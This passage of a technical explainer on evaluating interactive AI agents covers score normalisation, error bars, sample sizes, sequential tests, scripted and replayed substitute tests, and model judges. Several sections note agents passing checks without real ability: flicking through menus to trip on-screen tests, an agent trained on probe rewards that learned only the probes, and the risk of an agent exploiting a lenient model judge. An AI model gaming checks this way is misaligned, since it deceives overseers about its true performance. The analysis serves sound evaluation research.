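|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| Second game | 18% | 12% | 150% |
| Average | 31.5% | 51% | 100% |

The average of the two normalised scores is 100%, which suggests that the agent is as good as people. Dividing the averages gives $31.5/51$, or 62%. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the games differently:

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i H_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{H_i}{\sum_j H_j}\right)\frac{A_i}{H_i}$$

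The right-hand side is an average of the normalised scores, weighted by the human success rate in each game. People do well in the first game, so it gets most of the weight. The plain average weights both games equally, so a lead of six points in the second game cancels out a deficit of 45 points in the first.

Averaging the scores makes sense if each game matters equally, but the average becomes unreliable when the human success rate is low in some games. On the MineDojo tasks, where first-time players succeeded only about 19% of the time, an agent that succeeded 38% of the time would score 200%, which could offset poor results in other games. A small error in the human rate would also change that score a lot.

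The first SIMA project averaged ratios in this way, but it compared SIMA with other agents instead of people. The team trained a specialist agent for each environment, divided SIMA's performance by the specialist's, and gave every environment equal weight. On average, SIMA performed 67% better. Another averaging method could have given a different figure, because an environment where the specialist did badly can produce a very large ratio. But SIMA was significantly better than the specialist in each of the seven environments, so the conclusion that training on many games helped does not depend on the averaging.

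A change in the test can also make an old score misleading. For *SIMA 2*, the team made many of the programmed checks stricter. In some tasks, a message on the screen now has to stay there for several seconds, and in others the agent must stop acting soon after it finishes. The first SIMA has lower success rates on the new tests than on the old ones, so comparing its old score with SIMA 2's new one would underestimate the improvement. The team avoided this by running both agents on the new tests, and also collected new human scores.

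### What "human level" can mean

A normalised score of 100% means that an agent succeeded as often as a particular group of people on a particular mix of tasks. Calling this "human level" is misleading if it suggests that the agent could replace a person on any task.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes its computer-operating agent as surpassing human performance, but the evidence is weak. The agent succeeded on 72.6% of 361 tasks from a test called OSWorld, while the human success rate from an earlier study was 72.36%, a difference of less than one task. With 361 tasks, chance alone could easily move the agent's rate by four or five points in either direction, so its true normalised score could be between about 94% and 107%, even if the human rate were exact.

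The agent also benefited from making several attempts at each task, from which a model chose the one it judged best. Without this selection, a version of the agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 62.6%, or 87% of the human rate. Selection is a legitimate way to build a better system, and users may not care how many attempts it makes. But the system can't make several attempts and keep the best when a task has irreversible effects, such as sending an email.

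To support a claim of equality, researchers could decide before the test the largest gap they would ignore. If they chose 5%, they would call the agent equal to people only if the whole confidence interval for the normalised score were above 95%. The OSWorld result would not qualify, because its interval starts at about 94%. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence, because with a very small test researchers would rarely detect a difference between any two players.

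An overall score can also hide differences between skills. DeepMind's 2022 agent scored 93% overall but improved more at moving and handling objects than at answering questions, so its gap with humans may be larger in one of these skills than in the other.

The normalised score also depends on which people set the baseline. If the baseline were the Standardised Test Suite's average annotators, its experts would score about 137%.

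## Sample size, error bars and cost

Testing one agent live in the Playhouse took about 2,200 five-minute episodes on average, or 183 hours of setters' time, including the judging. A human baseline of the same size would take 367 hours, because a second person has to play the solver. Separate rating can take more time than the agent sessions. If five raters each spent 30 seconds on each of the roughly 7,700 instructions, they would need another 321 hours in total.

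DeepMind's team had evaluated over 500 agents on recorded situations by the time it published *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. Testing them all live would have taken about 92,000 hours, or more than 45 years of full-time work. It therefore helps to know the minimum number of sessions a comparison needs.

### The error in a success rate

If setters gave the same agent another 7,700 instructions, its success rate would come out slightly different by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate $p$ from $n$ independent instructions, it is

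$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75% success on 7,700 instructions, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 74% to 76%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many instructions.

Instructions in a live test are not independent, because many are given in the same house, by the same setter or on the same day with a slow network. DeepMind's team found that scores varied between setters, and between sessions with the same setter. Another instruction from the same setter therefore adds less information than one from a new setter.

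Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of instructions in each group, and $r$ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. If $r$ is 0, two verdicts from the same setter are no more alike than two from different setters, and if $r$ is 1, all of a setter's verdicts are the same. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

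Suppose 50 setters gave 154 instructions each and $r$ is 0.02 (the grouping and $r$ are invented). The design effect is $1 + 153 \times 0.02$, or about 4.1, so the standard error doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 points. The 7,700 instructions give about as much precision as 1,900 independent ones. At 75% success, even a correlation of 0.02 means the agent's underlying success rate varies between setters with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

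More hours from the same 50 setters would barely reduce the standard error. It would stay above 0.87 points however many instructions they gave, because the test would still sample only 50 people's habits. Splitting the same 7,700 instructions among 200 setters would reduce it to 0.65 points. Each setter would then work for just under an hour, but more people would have to learn the controls.

Published error bars may not account for episodes that share a setter. DeepMind's best Playroom agent had a live success rate of 59%, with a 95% interval of ±1.06 points. Under the formula for independent episodes, an interval that narrow requires about 8,300 episodes. The team had about 7,000 per agent on average, so the interval probably ignores shared setters. The problem is also common in tests of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)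 cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the example with 50 setters, ignoring the grouping makes the standard error about 50% too small.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

To compare two agents with true success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, researchers need roughly this many independent instructions for each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

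The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers a similar calculation.

The table assumes that one agent succeeds 75% of the time, the other succeeds more often, and each session contains 3.5 instructions. The last column also assumes a separate group of 50 setters for each agent and $r = 0.02$.

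| Gap | Independent instructions per agent | Sessions per agent | Setter hours per agent | Sessions per agent, allowing for 50 setters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 247 | 71 | 6 | 77 |
| 5 points | 1,091 | 312 | 26 | 542 |
| 2 points | 7,154 | 2,044 | 170 | No number is enough |

A gap of 10 points takes little work to detect, and grouping the instructions by setter barely matters because each setter gives only five or six. Fifty setters are too few to detect a gap of 2 points, no matter how many instructions they give, because their verdicts can never provide more information than 2,500 independent ones. If each setter gave 154 instructions, the researchers would need about 189 setters and 690 hours per agent.

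With the invented grouping, researchers could reliably detect a gap of only about 4 points from DeepMind's average of 2,200 sessions per agent, although that number looks sufficient to detect a gap of 2. The smallest gap they could actually detect depends on $r$, which they can estimate by measuring how much success rates differ between setters who tested the same agent.

### Sharing setters and situations

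If the same setters test both agents, much of the variation between setters cancels out. A setter who asks for difficult things lowers both agents' scores but has less effect on the difference between them. Using the same starting situations helps for the same reason.

Suppose two agents face the same 1,000 situations, again with invented results. Both succeed in 700 and both fail in 150. Only the first succeeds in 50, and only the second succeeds in 100, so their success rates are 75% and 80%. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 if each agent had faced a separate set of 1,000 situations. To detect this 5-point gap, researchers would need about 460 shared situations instead of 1,091 separate ones for each agent.

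*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models question by question in this way, and gives formulas for pairs that also fall into groups. The saving from pairing depends on how similar the agents are, and is almost nothing if they fail in unrelated situations.

Pairing is harder with a live setter. The software can load the same house for both agents, and the setter can repeat the same instruction, but by the second session the setter knows where the objects are. Having half of the setters start with each agent balances this effect between the agents. The two houses also stop matching once the agents start moving things, so only the first instruction starts from the same state in both sessions.

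Interleaving, or switching between agents throughout the test, guards against drift in how setters behave. It also gives both agents a similar share of slow network days.

When some setters have done more sessions than others, a mixed-effects model can still compare the agents fairly. One version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{agent}} + u_{\text{setter}} + v_{\text{house}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on an instruction. The agent has a fixed effect $\beta$, while $u$ and $v$ describe how much easier or harder than average each setter and each house is. The model treats these as random draws from a wider population of setters and houses, and estimates how much they vary. It can then compare the agents after allowing for who tested them and where. It cannot rescue a badly planned test. If one group of setters saw only the first agent and another group only the second, the model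 has little basis for telling a better agent from easier setters.

### What the error bars include

More instructions reduce only part of the uncertainty. Ignoring some overlaps, the squared standard error of a success rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{setter}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{situation}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n}$$

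for $S$ setters, $K$ starting situations, $J$ raters, $T$ training runs and $n$ attempts. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. The last one includes the agent's own randomness, since many agents choose among likely actions by chance and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It also includes raters' occasional slips, while the rater term covers lasting differences, such as one rater being stricter than another.

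Training contributes to the error because the same method and data can produce agents of different quality, depending on the "seed" that determines the random numbers used in training. Suppose that the success rates of agents from different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one agent then gives little evidence about a 2-point difference between training methods, even after 183 hours. Dividing the same sessions among three agents from different seeds would reduce this part of the error to 1.7 points without using more setter time, but the researchers would have to pay for three training runs. If they only want to know how good one finished agent is, they can ignore this part of the error.

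The 2020 team trained each type of Playroom agent twice, then chose one of the two for the human tests based on its results on scripted probe tasks. The error bars from the human tests therefore do not include variation between training runs.

For the Playhouse, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives error bars for the Standardised Test Suite, in which each agent attempted 160 recorded situations ten times. The bars show the standard error across all 1,600 attempts, so they include variation from the agent's randomness and raters' mistakes, but not from different training runs or the way live setters react to an agent. They also seem to treat the ten attempts at each situation as independent, even though a hard situation is hard on every attempt. If the correlation $r$ between attempts at the same situation were 0.4 (an invented value), the standard error at 75% success would rise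 from 1.1 to 2.3 points. The larger figure is the uncertainty in how well the agent would do in new situations of the same kind. For these 160 situations alone, even 1.1 would be slightly too large, because the choice of situations would no longer add random variation.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* reports 95% intervals for the main SIMA agent across tasks and three training runs with different seeds, so the intervals include variation between training runs. In the commercial games, each task had only one episode, so the intervals include the agent's randomness but cannot separate it from differences between tasks. They do not treat judges as a separate source of variation, and setters are not a source because the instructions were fixed.

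Each agent compared with SIMA was trained only once, including the specialists, which were each trained on a single environment. The team checked SIMA's lead over the specialists with a permutation test, which shuffles the two agents' labels many times and counts how often a gap at least as large appears by chance. The p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.036 across the seven environments. The test cannot show whether a particular specialist had an unlucky training run, but it is unlikely that all seven did.

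### Stopping early

Live evaluation costs even more in robotics, because someone has to reset the objects after each trial. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) compared robot policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, in 1,800 real-world trials. The comparisons were blind and randomised to keep the people running the trials from favouring one policy. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition. The team aimed for success rates around 50%, where 50 trials per policy can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more, so it also combined results across tasks.

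If researchers see no clear winner after 50 trials, then run 50 more and repeat an ordinary statistical test, they will get too many false alarms, because each test is another chance to mistake chance variation for a real difference. Testing the data five times, at evenly spaced points, raises a 5% false alarm rate to about 14%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. Researchers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false alarm rate. Software then calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each stage, while keeping the overall false alarm rate within the chosen limit. After every pair of trials, the researchers check whether they have reached one of these combinations.

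In one experiment, a robot tried to fold a towel 50 times with each of two policies, which succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. With STEP, the researchers would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on whether they had set the maximum at 50, 200 or 500. A higher maximum would therefore have added only a few trials. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods and 1,500 for the full test.

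The savings in trials disappear when the policies have similar success rates. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, and the STEP test was inconclusive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of this size requires allowing up to about 500 trials per policy, close to the 491 given by the sample-size formula above.

Giving credit for partly completed tasks can save more. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe N-SCORE, a sequential test that works like a series of bets on the new policy. The bettor starts with $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials the total becomes

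$$X_{n+1} = \left[1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right]X_n$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is the size of the bet. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore stop at 20 and accept the new policy with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If $\xi$ were always 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded would be enough, provided the old policy never won a pair. In practice, N-SCORE adjusts the bet as results come in.

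Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied several sequential tests to Toyota's results. On five tasks with real robots, which took 500 trials, stopping early would have reduced the number of trials by 16 to 25% when scoring only success or failure, and by about 45% with partial credit. For the apple-cutting task, none of the tests could separate the policies by success rate within 50 trials each, but N-SCORE separated them after 29 with partial credit. However, partial credit measures progress through a task rather than how often the robot finishes it. A robot that often gets five sixths of the way through making breakfast may score higher than one that finishes more often, even though its owner might prefer the second.

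Comparing many agents also increases the number of trials each comparison needs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the usual correction divides the permitted risk of error among all of them. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead transfers the permitted risk from settled pairs to the remaining ones, and uses the results so far to choose which policy to test next. With four robot policies, this took about half as many trials as the usual correction. On artificial data the savings were smaller, from under 1% to 37%. With seven policies and a limit of 5,106 trials, the method identified the two worst but could not rank the other five.

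All three methods assume independent trials, so researchers should not treat each instruction in a live test as a separate trial. A test that did so could stop after a few sessions with one unusually easy setter. A better unit would be a pair of sessions in which one setter tests both agents in random order. Each agent's score would be the share of instructions it completed, which N-SCORE can use because it lies between 0 and 1. If software picks a setter at random from a pool for each pair, repeated visits by the same person do less harm, but the result still applies only to that pool.

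## Scripted tests and replayed situations as substitutes

Every live session takes up a person for its whole length, so DeepMind's team used tests that took less of people's time for most of its day-to-day work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* measures how well three of these tests predicted live results.

The team used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests put the same agents:

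$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s ranks in the two tests. $\rho$ is 1 if both tests rank the agents in the same order, and about 0 if the tests are unrelated. A substitute test that swaps the best two of four agents and ranks the other two correctly has a $\rho$ of 0.8.

| Cheaper test | Correlation with live results | Pairs of agents in the same order |
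|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.46 | about 66% |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | about 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | about 81% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the substitute test and the live test agree on which of two randomly chosen agents is better, assuming the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Random guessing would agree with the live test 50% of the time.

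### Prediction loss

Prediction loss gives idle steps the same weight as decisive ones, and an example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose a person takes 40 seconds to follow an instruction, about average for the Playhouse. At 15 steps a second, that is 600 steps, and at the average idling rate of 69%, the person is idle in 414 of them. In each idle step, agent A gives idling a probability of 95% and agent B gives it 93%. When the person grasps the ball, A gives that action 5% and B gives it 90%.

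$$\text{A's advantage on idle steps: } 414 \times \ln\frac{0.95}{0.93} \approx 8.8$$

$$\text{B's advantage on the grasp: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

If A and B predict the other steps equally well, A has the lower loss, even though B is 18 times as likely to grasp the ball at the right moment.

This problem arose in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. Agents that had practised in the Playroom predicted people's movements worse than agents that had only learned from recordings, but they did better on the scripted probe tasks, and human raters judged them successful more often.

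The loss can also lead researchers to stop training too early. They often stop when the loss on held-out recordings is lowest, because after that point an agent may only be memorising its training data. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that agents stopped at this point always did worse with live setters than agents that trained for longer. Larger versions of MIA also did better in live sessions than smaller ones, although their held-out losses were about the same.

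Prediction loss is still useful for spotting very bad agents, since it is very easy to compute and available throughout training. It is much less informative about good agents, whose losses tend to cluster near the best achievable value.

The 2020 team also tried a quick measure of what agents did. They put the agent in a recorded situation and checked whether the first object it lifted was the one the person had lifted. Idle steps don't affect the result, but an agent loses credit for choosing a different object that fits the instruction equally well, and the measure doesn't apply to requests that involve no lifting.

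### Scripted probe tasks

The table lists the rules of the six scripted probe tasks from 2020 and the success rates of people, the best agent of that year, and an agent that received no images.

| Task | Instruction | What passes | People | Best agent | Agent without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | Getting within 1 metre in 30 seconds | 84% | 69% | 17% |
| Lift | Lift an X | Raising an X above 1 metre without picking up anything else first | 93% | 79% | 0% |
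| Position | Put an X near a Y | Any X coming within 1 metre of any Y | 65% | 37% | 2% |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | A first answer on the list of accepted colours | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| Existence | Is there an X in the room? | The right yes or no | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | The right number, from 0 to 5 | 85% | 28% | 28% |

People averaged only 80%, although the tasks are elementary, and did worst at putting one object near another.

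The agent without images shows how much an agent can score by guessing. It did as well at counting as the best agent, because the answer was usually zero, one or two, so the best agent's 28% is no evidence that it could count. The best agent's 57% on colour questions is stronger evidence of ability than its 72% on existence questions, because it beat the agent without images by 43 percentage points on colour and only 16 on existence.

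Corrections to the program can affect scores as much as differences between agents do. In 2020, the four main agents scored between 27% and 34% at counting. A later correction to MIA's counting script changed the score by up to 30%, so a similar correction could exceed the gap between the highest and lowest of the 2020 scores. If it raised every agent's score equally, their ranking would stay the same, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

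Probe tasks are good for answering narrow questions that live setters would rarely happen to test. For example, the 2020 team wanted to know whether an agent could recognise an orange duck if it had seen ducks and orange things but never an orange duck. They removed about 23,000 episodes containing orange ducks from the training data. They then asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also held ducks of other colours, and to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

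The probe tasks are weaker as a guide to overall ability. Their correlation with live results, 0.64, is better than prediction loss's, but DeepMind's team found them least reliable for agents that were already fairly competent. The team also had to write each task before finding out whether it would predict live results.

### Training an agent on the probe tasks

The strongest evidence against relying on probe tasks comes from an agent trained on them. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used the programs' output on the six tasks as rewards. The agent did well on those tasks, but human raters gave it a low success rate on the 162 situations of the harder Standardised Test Suite.

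The setters' requests in these situations included "Form a triangle with blocks in play room" and "Hit the vehicle with the animal". An agent that has practised only six templates does not need to learn what a triangle of blocks looks like, or that a toy bus is a vehicle.

Training on the scripted tasks helped little with requests that people had made up. The difficulty of the requests does not fully explain this, because an agent trained on human feedback did much better in the same situations. That agent also beat the imitation-trained agent on all six probe tasks and roughly doubled the success rate at positioning objects, although it had never received a reward from the probe programs.

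The team describes the script-trained agent as struggling with humans, but raters judged it from recorded situations, with no live setter. The result is still a serious problem for probe tasks, because their correlation with live results came mainly from agents that had not trained on them. Once researchers train an agent to pass a probe, a high score may show only that the agent has learned the probe.

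### Video rating with replayed setters

In the 2020 video rating, raters judged about 10,000 episodes per agent in which the software replayed a recorded setter. Live sessions that year also needed raters afterwards, so video rating saved all of the setters' time.

The team compared several ways of training an agent, some of which added matching exercises or practice to behavioural cloning. In the matching exercises, the agent learned to tell whether an instruction belonged to the scene in front of it and which coloured objects were in view. During practice, it acted in the Playroom and received rewards for playing like a person. The probe scores below are simple averages of the six tasks.

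| Solver | Probe tasks | Video rating |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning without images | 20% | 2% |
| Behavioural cloning | 28% | 20% |
| Cloning and matching exercises | 45% | 37% |
| Cloning, matching exercises and practice | 52% | 47% |
| The same, with some practice on replayed setters | 57% | 57% |
| People | 80% | above 90% |

Both tests rank the agents in the same order, but the agent without images does much better on the probe tasks than in video rating, because half of the probe tasks are questions with few likely answers. The best agent also comes closer to human performance on the probe tasks, where its success rate is 71% of the human rate, compared with less than 64% in video rating. This is mainly because people score lower when programs grade them than when human raters do.

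The team also tested four agents in live sessions, which ranked them in the same order as video rating and gave similar success rates. The best agent did slightly better with live setters (59.01%) than in video rating (57.02%), even though its practice with replayed setters might have raised its video score.

This is good evidence that a replayed setter can replace a live one when the request is short and simple. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because the team left out requests that needed the setter to respond. The agents also differed greatly in ability, and it is much easier to distinguish agents with success rates of 20% and 57% than agents with rates of 55% and 57%.

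### How the Standardised Test Suite works

The Standardised Test Suite (STS) also replays recordings of people, but every agent starts from the same small set of moments. The team chose these from a month of recordings of pairs of people in the Playhouse, none of which they had used for training. They picked ten situations, called scenarios, in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions. Most categories follow the prompts that live setters receive. Within each category, the team chose easy and hard examples by intuition, so that the test could distinguish among weak agents as well as among strong ones.

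In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The software recreates the house and replays the recording up to a chosen moment. During the replay, the agent sees what the human solver saw while its avatar repeats the solver's recorded actions, so its memory builds up as though it had walked through the house itself.

At the takeover point, the agent starts choosing its own actions and continues for a fixed time, producing a new recording called a continuation. One agent picked up the pillow and touched the right candle. Another attempt failed because the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

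The takeover point affects how hard the scenario is. The agent might take over when the setter gives the instruction, or only after the person in the replay has walked up to the right shelf. In the second case, the person has already found the shelf, so the scenario tests handling objects more than finding them.

Each agent attempts every scenario ten times to average out chance, which gives 1,600 continuations. Raters judge the recordings, and the team ranks agents by the share of continuations that succeed.

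Because all agents face the same situations, researchers can also see which types of request each one handles well or badly. For example, most of DeepMind's agents were bad at arranging objects, while the best agent was very good at yes/no questions. A live test can also give success rates by type of request, but each agent gets different requests within each type.

### How much time the STS saves

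The STS needed less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing did. A live test took 183 hours on average, so the STS took at most about 31 hours per agent.

The STS may save time mainly by collecting fewer verdicts, with faster rating contributing only a little. A live test yields about 7,700 verdicts in 183 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If each of the 1,600 STS continuations gets one rating, the STS yields about a fifth as many verdicts in 31 hours, or one every 70 seconds. Collecting fewer verdicts is reasonable because agents that face identical situations need fewer attempts for a fair comparison. But the STS covers only 160 situations, while live setters make up thousands of requests.

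The team could also test 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer people, or about seven times as many per person. These figures exclude the one-time work of choosing the scenarios and the work of building software that can save and restore a whole simulated house.

### How far to trust the correlation

The STS's correlation of 0.81 comes from a small number of agents. The published p-values allow a rough count, because a correlation is usually tested with

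$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

For the probe tasks, $\rho$ is 0.64 and the p-value is 0.003, which is consistent with a sample of 19 agents. The p-value of 0.045 for prediction loss is consistent with 19 or 20.

With so few agents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 0.56 to 0.92 for the STS, from 0.26 to 0.85 for the probe tasks, and from just above 0 to 0.76 for prediction loss. The STS is probably the best of the three, but its lead over the probe tasks could be partly due to chance.

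Most of the agents also seem to have been variants of MIA. Some had more or fewer parameters, others had trained on a quarter or a sixteenth of the data, and one received no images. Weak agents like these make a high correlation easier to achieve, because almost any sensible test will rank them near the bottom.

Suppose that there are ten weak agents and ten strong ones. A test always ranks the strong agents above the weak ones, but within each group its order is random. On average, its correlation with the true ranking would still be

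$$\frac{25}{33.25} \approx 0.75$$

where 33.25 is the variance of the ranks from 1 to 20, and 25 is the part that comes from the difference between the two groups. A test like this would be useless for choosing between two strong agents, which is usually what researchers want to do. The STS appears to be better than that, since the team reports that it distinguishes agents across the whole range of ability. But the correlation alone cannot show this.

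The 0.81 correlation may also be too low, because live results contain random error that even a perfect substitute would not match. If the live test and the STS each had a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between agents, the correlation without random error would be about $0.81/0.9$, or 0.90.

The STS has not been shown to rank very different agents equally well. Results from a newer test, *AgentVQA* (2026), are somewhat encouraging for tests without live interaction in general. *AgentVQA* ranks AI models by their answers to questions about images, without letting them act. Across 12 models, its ranking for spatial planning had a correlation of 0.895 with their ranking on SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which models act in simulated environments. The comparison covers only the *AgentVQA* category closest to SpatialWorld, and SpatialWorld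 is also an automatic benchmark, so it does not show that such a test can predict results with live setters.

Researchers could also make a correlation look stronger than it is. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that researchers can choose scenarios by how well they agree with live results. If they chose them using twenty agents and then reported the correlation for the same twenty, some of the agreement would come from fitting the scenarios to those agents. They would need to check the correlation on agents not used in the selection.

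Repeated use creates a similar problem. The team evaluated more than 500 agents, and its STS scores rose by 24%, though some of that could be luck. If 500 equally good agents took the test with a standard error of 1.1 points, the highest score would be about 3 points above their true rate. This is probably too little to explain the rise, but the team may also have favoured changes that helped only with these 160 scenarios. Testing on new scenarios can show whether this happened. The team planned to add them in batches and continue scoring agents on older versions to keep results comparable.

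Equal gains in the STS score may also reflect different amounts of progress. An agent might rise quickly from 40% to 60% by mastering the easy and medium scenarios, then appear to stall because the rest are much harder. It may still be improving on those without completing any yet.

### What a silent setter cannot test

In the STS, the setter does nothing after the takeover. The recording still contains the setter's later actions, but they were responses to a different solver and would often make no sense. The STS therefore cannot test a conversation, or a handover in which the setter has to take the object.

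This could penalise behaviour that people like. If a setter says "Put the ball in the box" in a room with a white ball and a red one, a good solver may ask which ball to use. The team instructed raters who gave feedback for training to mark such a question as progress. In the STS the agent would get no reply, and an agent that guessed might score higher.

Some requests also remain hard to judge. In at least seven of the 162 scenarios in the later, harder suite, the setter asks the solver to hand something over but cannot take it. Raters had to decide whether bringing the object close enough counted as handing it over.

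The team suggests splitting a recorded conversation into separate scenarios, each of which tests the agent's next reply. Each scenario starts from the recorded conversation up to that point, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. If the agent's first answer would have confused the setter, its second is still tested as if that confusion had not happened.

Software can also play the setter. *HODAgent* (2026) tests humanoid robots in simulation, with a simulated user that talks with the robot and can interrupt it during a task. An episode counts as a full success only if the robot completes the task and deals with the user appropriately. The simulated user restores some of the interaction, but the result depends on how realistically it behaves.

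The STS is also limited to environments that can return to an exact earlier state. Software can put every object in the Playhouse back where it was, but in a real kitchen someone would have to put back every cup before each of the ten attempts, and a small difference in position might change whether the robot could pick one up. For this reason, the team considered the method probably impractical outside simulation. Other researchers could not simply run the Playhouse version either, because DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools.

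### Stricter automatic tests in SIMA 2

In commercial games, automatic tests often look for an on-screen message, such as one that appears when a player collects something. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes tests in No Man's Sky and Valheim that detect these messages with text-recognition software. *SIMA 2* extends automatic tests to eight commercial games and also uses pixel colours and the agent's key presses. These tests are still scripted, but the SIMA Team changed them to address some weaknesses of the Playroom's probe tasks.

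One change requires the right text to stay on screen for several seconds. Without this rule, an agent told to open the map could pass the test by flicking through every menu. The Playroom's positioning task had the same weakness, because it gave a point for carrying an object past its target.

Other tests limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing the task. An agent that gathers wood and then keeps hitting trees may have succeeded out of habit, without detecting that the task was complete. Staying still is evidence that the agent detected this, although it could also have got stuck at the right moment. These tests may be stricter than a live setter, who might not mind a few extra steps.

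The team also added many more chained tasks, in which the agent gets the next instruction only after completing the last one. These tasks are closer to a live session than single instructions are, because mistakes carry over. If the agent wanders off after the first step, or closes a menu it will need again, the second step becomes harder. But the next instruction is the same whatever the agent did, whereas a live setter could notice the closed menu and ask the agent to reopen it.

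These changes make accidental success less likely, but the tests still cover only results that a program can detect from the screen or the agent's actions. SIMA 2 may also have learned to satisfy the programs, as DeepMind's script-trained agent did. Part of SIMA 2's training used rewards from automatically checked tasks, and its training examples included standing still after finishing.

The evidence suggests that SIMA 2 improved at more than what the automatic checks required. It roughly doubled the first SIMA's average success rate both on the automatic tests and on tasks that human raters judged from recordings. It also beat the first SIMA by more than 10% in both ASKA and Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its training. SIMA 2 was much less likely to learn only what the checks required because its training tasks were far more varied than the six Playroom templates, and because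 it started from a Gemini model that already understood a wide range of language.

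## Simulated users and model judges

A live test uses people to give instructions and judge results. A model can do either job, but its mistakes affect the score differently in each. If a model judge accepts a failed attempt, the recorded score is wrong, but a person can still watch the recording and correct the verdict. A mistake by a model giving instructions changes the attempt itself. For example, if the model volunteers an order number that most customers would have to look up, the agent skips a difficult part of the task. Even a perfect judge would record a success, because the agent did succeed, and the recording can't show how it would have done with a customer who gave less information.

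### A judge trained on human verdicts

DeepMind's team built a model judge for the Playroom in 2020. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes a neural network that receives the setter's instruction and a video of what the solver saw, skipping some frames to save computing. It outputs $\hat{y}$, the probability that the solver succeeded. The team trained it on raters' verdicts about pairs of people following instructions, by minimising

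$$-\left[\,y \ln \hat{y} + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat{y})\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater marked a success and 0 otherwise. Confident wrong answers cost the most. Because raters had accepted nearly all of these episodes, the team trained the network on equal numbers of successes and failures. It also practised telling a video's own instruction from one that belonged to another episode, which improved its accuracy by about 3%.

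The model's balanced accuracy was 82% on new episodes between people, but only 62% on episodes by the best agent. Guessing would give 50%, and human raters averaged about 90%. The model was trained only on episodes between people, and agents probably fail in ways that people rarely do.

The model was much better at estimating overall success rates than at classifying individual episodes. Across many versions of the agent, its estimates closely followed the human raters' figures, with an $R^2$ of 0.923, meaning that a straight line accounts for 92% of the variation. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 episodes are successes and the model also labels 60 as successes. With a balanced accuracy of about 62%, it would have wrongly rejected 18 successes and wrongly accepted 18 failures.

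Such a judge can help compare agents similar to the ones the team checked it on. It is nearly useless for deciding whether a particular episode succeeded, and its errors may no longer cancel out when a new kind of agent fails in new ways. The team also hoped to train agents directly on the model's verdicts. That would be risky because the judge accepts 18 out of 40 failures, so an agent could raise its score considerably without getting better at the task.

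### SIMA 2's Gemini judge

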